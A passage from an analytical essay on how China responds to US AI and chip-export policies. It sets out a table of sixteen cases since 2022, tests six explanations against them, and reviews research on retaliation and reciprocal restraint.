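Chinese experts' views of these designs are hard to find, and the closest comments address other parts of the dispute. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing told Global Times (2026) that chip export controls risk raising costs and fragmenting supply chains, but did not discuss tracking. Liu Chong's proposals for managing AI risk after the September summit would let both countries keep their core technology secret. That secrecy might be compatible with a system that revealed only the chips' locations, but it might rule out a processor open to both sides' engineers.

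A jointly run system could at best address the cyberspace regulator's complaint, but Chinese officials who want companies to buy from Huawei would still have a reason to leave American chips in Hong Kong.

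## Which conditions make a response rhetorical, matching or costly?

Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell, which is hard to explain if states simply retaliate when harmed. Harm is one of six conditions that might explain how a rival responds. The others are whether the rival has leverage, how large the capability gap is, whether anyone can verify compliance, whether the act is part of containment or was drafted without the rival, and whether a summit or truce is near.

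The table covers the main AI and compute cases since 2022, leaving out statements by companies.

| Act | Type | Who bore the burden | Response | Delay | Could the rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, 2022 | Promise | Almost nobody | China: matching commitment, in narrower words | Over two years | No |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Binding rule | China | Criticism, then countermeasures | 66 days, then seven to nine months | Yes |
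| US declaration on military AI, February 2023 | Open declaration | Almost nobody | Near silence | None | The text, but not armies' conduct |
| Wider US chip controls, October 2023 | Binding rule | China | Countermeasure | 3 days | Yes |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Binding rule | American developers | No matching commitment | None | The order, but not companies' reports |
| American UN resolution, March 2024 | Recommendation | Nobody | China co-sponsored it | By the vote | Nothing to check |
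| Chinese UN resolution, July 2024 | Recommendation | Nobody | US co-sponsored it | By the vote | Nothing to check |
| US chip controls and blacklistings, December 2024 | Binding rule | China | Countermeasure | 1 day | Yes |
| US bill to track chips, May 2025 | Proposed rule | Chipmakers and buyers, if enacted | Criticism, then a countermeasure | Under three months | The text, but not the chips' software |
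| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Plan | Nobody directly | Counter-statement, mostly prepared earlier | 3 days | The text |
| US blacklist extended to subsidiaries, September 2025 | Binding rule | China | Countermeasure, soon suspended | 10 days | Yes |
| Chinese rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Binding rule | Foreign chipmakers | Criticism, with a tariff threat | 1 day | Yes |
| US offer of H200 chips, December 2025 | Offer | US, in lost advantage | Countermeasure: limits on imports | About a month | Deliveries, but not hidden functions |
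| Chinese proposals on military AI, June 2026 | Proposal | Nobody | Silence | None | No |
| WAICO, July 2026 | Institution | China, in money | Criticism | About a month | Membership, but not all funding |
| US limits on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Binding rule | China | Criticism, with a threat | 1 day | Yes |

China answered four of the five American export restrictions with countermeasures and has so far answered the fifth with a threat. Only one act led to a matching commitment, and it concerned who decides to use nuclear weapons rather than what anyone builds. No government has matched a limit on compute, mainly because none has offered one. Biden's executive order came closest, but it only required developers to report large training runs and did not limit them.

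### Harm and leverage

Harm as an explanation fits best in December 2024, when China's mineral ban followed the American controls by a day. The ban was only part of the response. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025) reports that four Chinese industry associations urged companies on the day of the ban to be cautious about buying American chips. Around that time, China also revisited its approval of an American chipmaker's merger, because US export rules conflicted with the company's promise to keep supplying Chinese customers.

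The H200 offer fits the condition worst, since it helped Chinese AI developers and Beijing still blocked most of the sales. Almost any policy harms somebody in China, so the condition would no longer help explain Beijing's responses if it were broadened to include possible harm to Huawei, which makes competing chips.

A government that wants to retaliate also needs leverage. This condition best fits the events of October 2025, when China's rare-earth rules helped it win a suspension of the American rule on subsidiaries within three weeks. China had already shown that such restrictions could do harm. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that China's 2024 ban on exporting these metals created shortages in the United States.

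Leverage is a poor explanation for China's response in November 2026. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that the new chip rule was "the worst situation possible for China". Beijing could have retaliated by simply letting the pause on its mineral ban expire, but it extended the pause.

China probably still had leverage. A year earlier, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) had reported that no Western project to replace Chinese supplies was likely to reach a useful scale within 12 months. Leverage seems to be a better explanation of which countermeasure China chose than of its decision to use one.

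### The capability gap and verification

A state that is behind has reason to refuse limits that would keep it behind and to protect industries that can't yet compete. If Beijing was mainly protecting its own chipmakers, this would explain the H200 case, which is hard to explain by harm.

The Lima statement is the worst fit. China was behind the United States in both AI and nuclear warheads when it agreed to human control over nuclear weapons. It could agree easily because the promise did not affect its position in either.

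The capability gap also changes too slowly to explain why China banned exports after one chip rule but only complained after another. China has been short of compute throughout. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

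Verification also explains some cases better than others. It fits the H20 dispute best, because Beijing complained about functions that Chinese buyers couldn't easily check. Lima is again the worst fit, because the two governments agreed without any way to check each other's promises.

Verification would probably matter much more for a promise that required a sacrifice. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are often the same technology. Inspectors with enough access to tell them apart would also see a state's military and commercial secrets. None of the cases since 2022 tests this argument.

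### Who wrote the text, and what came with it?

Who drafted each text best explains why China refused the Seoul blueprint but accepted the Lima statement, although the two texts also differed in wording, which may also have affected China's decisions.

The American UN resolution of March 2024 fits this pattern worst. China co-sponsored it even though the United States had written it and had widened its chip controls only five months earlier. China can evidently tolerate American authorship and containment when a text imposes no obligations.

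Research on ordinary bargaining gives some reason to take the drafting explanation seriously. *A Preference for War* (Trager, 2024) used a survey experiment on a large national sample of American adults to study how fairness affects a leader's incentives. It concluded that leaders have less reason to accept settlements that look imposed, and that aggressive public rhetoric makes it harder for an adversary to compromise. The experiment did not concern AI, but a Chinese leader who signed an American text under the threat of new chip controls would presumably face the same difficulty.

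### Summits and truces

The explanation that a summit was approaching fits best in November 2026, when China threatened countermeasures, hosted Trump two days later and then extended the mineral concession. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, explained Beijing's reasoning in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She said China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls", and that restoring its rare-earth controls would wreck the truce.

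October 2025 fits the pattern least well. Beijing issued its most ambitious controls three weeks before Xi met Trump in Busan, although those three weeks left time to negotiate.

Beijing may also have held back in November because it didn't blame Trump. Garcia Herrero thought Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions within his administration, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with him. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly attributed the rule to domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". Beijing had no comparable relationship to protect in the last weeks of Biden's presidency.

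Events over the next two months should help distinguish between these explanations. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December, and the truce expires on 10 January. If Beijing is holding back because of these dates, a countermeasure becomes more likely once the meeting is over and the truce has lapsed. If Beijing is protecting its relationship with Trump, it may wait longer.

### How often do states retaliate?

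Retaliation has historically been unusual. *The Determinants of Retaliation in International Economic Conflict* (Mertens 2022, unpublished draft) examines 2,007 episodes between 1945 and 2010 in which one state threatened or imposed sanctions or similar measures on another. It follows each pair of states from five years before the first measure to five years after it, which allows comparisons of the same pair over time.

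The chance that a target would take economic measures against the sender in a given year was about 4 per cent when the sender had no such measures in place against the target, and about 8 per cent when it did. Only the difference counts as retaliation, because states sometimes sanction each other for unrelated reasons.

The chance varied with the sender's circumstances:

| Circumstance | Estimated effect |
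|---|---|
| Sender's economy larger than the target's | 6 per cent yearly chance of measures against it |
| Sender's economy smaller than the target's | 13 per cent yearly chance |
| An international organisation supports the sender | About 5 percentage points lower |
| The target has something to gain by cooperating | About 5 percentage points lower |

China has responded to American chip controls far more often than is typical. It took countermeasures within ten months of four of the five restrictions, and it responded to all five under the definition in Mertens's main analysis, which counts threats as well as measures. Comparing five hand-picked cases with a yearly average is crude, but the difference is large enough to matter.

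The relative size of the two economies doesn't explain it, because even the higher rate is only 13 per cent. Mertens notes that a state controlling a "chokepoint" may find it easier to impose costs than its size suggests, which fits China's position in minerals. The data also end in 2010. Liu and Mertens report in *The Target Strikes Back* that China and Russia traditionally called sanctions illegitimate, but both passed laws on their own economic measures in 2021. An average from earlier decades may therefore understate how often either would retaliate today.

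*Coercive Diplomacy and Economic Sanctions Reciprocity* found that targets were more likely to retaliate if they were wealthier, less democratic or more dependent on trade with the sender. China fits this description fairly well. But targets were also more likely to retaliate when the original dispute was less important, which is hard to reconcile with China's conduct over chips. Both analyses use the same sanctions dataset, so they are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

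Neither concerns AI, but the finding about gains from cooperation is useful here. In November 2026 China could keep its tariff relief by keeping to the truce. American chip controls lack the other protection, endorsement by an international organisation, and Washington's hostility to UN oversight of AI makes such an endorsement hard to imagine.

### How do people react to a rival's restraint?

No survey experiment seems to have tested how officials or the public react when a rival country limits its own AI. The nearest evidence concerns a rival developing AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing them. Support might not fall by the same 14 points if the other country stopped,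 since people may be quicker to arm than to disarm.

Americans seem less worried about the race when asked about safety rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. The two polls are compatible, because a voter can want tighter rules for chatbots and still want weapons that match a rival's.

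Other work is further from the question:

- **Messages about an arms race.** GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment on ways of warning Americans about a race with China. It concludes that such warnings have to explain the policy trade-offs.
- **An imagined crisis.** *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal test on 42 members of an online forum. About half imagined a Chinese AI breakthrough before estimating the chances of cooperation between the two countries. The sample is too small and unusual to say much about governments.
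- **Chinese students.** A survey reported by the Jamestown Foundation asked about a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, but not about a pause by the United States alone. The students ranked AI lowest among possible causes of human extinction.

The most relevant experiments on restraint concern military bases. In April and May 2021, two groups of American adults read about a future Russian leader who closes some of Russia's Arctic bases and offers to consider closing more. They decided whether the United States should reduce its own Arctic bases. The two groups' scenarios differed in which country was stronger in the region, and the number of bases Russia closed varied randomly within each group.

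| Starting position | Russia closes | Americans in favour of reducing US bases |
|---|---|---|
| US stronger (2,186 people) | 1 of 7 bases | 37 per cent |
| US stronger | 5 of 7 bases | 45 per cent |
| Russia stronger (2,389 people) | 1 of 9 bases | 18 per cent |
| Russia stronger | 7 of 9 bases | 44 per cent |

The size of the concession mattered much more to people whose own side was weaker. A small concession left their side weaker, while the large one reversed the local balance. Trust alone did little to make people reciprocate. When Russia was stronger and closed one base, Americans were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the Russian leader wanted peace if he had a peaceful reputation rather than an aggressive one. But his reputation made almost no difference to whether they would reduce American bases.

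If Chinese leaders think similarly about AI, a short American pause that left the United States well ahead might persuade them that Washington was sincere without leading them to slow down. That is a large assumption, because the participants were ordinary Americans, bases are easier to count than training runs, and Chinese officials face different political pressures. Still, the result raises doubt about whether Osgood's small steps work when the stronger side takes them.

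### Why sixteen cases can't settle the question

Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 possible combinations, so with only 16 cases, at least 48 combinations are missing. The conditions also change together. Between December 2024 and November 2026, the United States got a new president, China learned how effective its mineral controls were, and the two governments agreed a truce. Any of these could help explain why China's response was milder the second time.

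The cases aren't independent either. All sixteen involve the United States and China, and twelve begin with an American act and four with a Chinese one. China's rare-earth rules appear twice, once as a response and once as an act the United States responded to. Only one of the four Chinese acts did the United States much harm, so the cases provide little evidence about when the United States retaliates.

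Some responses were ready before the act they supposedly answered. The Chinese plan of July 2025 is the clearest example, and officials had probably prepared much of the mineral policy in advance too. In these cases, the delay in the table measures how quickly a government published its response, not how quickly it decided on one.

Secret responses create the opposite problem, because they can be hard to identify. American officials complained in 2026 that magnets from China were arriving slowly. The delay could have been deliberate pressure, ordinary bureaucracy or both, and an importer waiting for a licence can't tell which. A Chinese company that quietly buys fewer American chips after a call from a regulator leaves even less evidence. The table's entries for silence and criticism are therefore the least certain.

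Restraint can be just as invisible. Mertens points out that the prospect of retaliation deters some governments from acting at all. Washington may have abandoned several chip rules it would otherwise have issued under the understanding that followed Busan. If so, China's leverage was most effective where no rule was issued, and nobody can list those cases.

Even published texts are open to different readings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the Lima statement as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command systems, which would be a much more substantial commitment than the statement's wording contains.

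### What would make a unilateral step credible?

Chinese and American specialists tend to start from different complaints. Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain its AI development. Xiao wants both countries to define the areas too sensitive for cooperation and then stop expanding them. They could work together in other areas and keep official channels open during a crisis.

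Washington could take the first of these steps alone by publishing a limit on its chip controls and keeping to it. China would notice any breach as soon as a new rule appeared, so the promise would be unusually easy to check. It would also be costly, because Washington would give up the freedom to close loopholes.

American policy has moved the other way. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the November rule's description of itself as "a logical extension of existing controls", the sort of expansion Xiao objects to. The November rule also formally repealed Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier set of chip regulations. The United States had never enforced those regulations, so Beijing had little reason to treat their repeal as a concession.

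Western researchers put more weight on what a rival can observe. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would join to keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. A government might still hide an unmarked system, so the scheme would work better for ordinary military products than for a secret programme.

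Patell and Guest note that a record of restraint makes later promises more believable, and that rivals may not distinguish a government from its country's companies. They cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. An American promise that covered only the Pentagon might therefore do little to reassure the Chinese government.

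How much reassurance China would need is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, the United States could slow down with less risk than its officials suppose. But Z.AI's plan to build self-improving systems suggests that at least one Chinese company is racing towards something similar, though a company's ambition doesn't show what the state intends.

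Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with research on verification and shared safety protocols, which they consider less likely than some other safety work to expose secrets or strengthen a rival. Their example is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. Washington gained if Soviet weapons became safer, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety technique would have to meet the same two conditions, and some would not, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.
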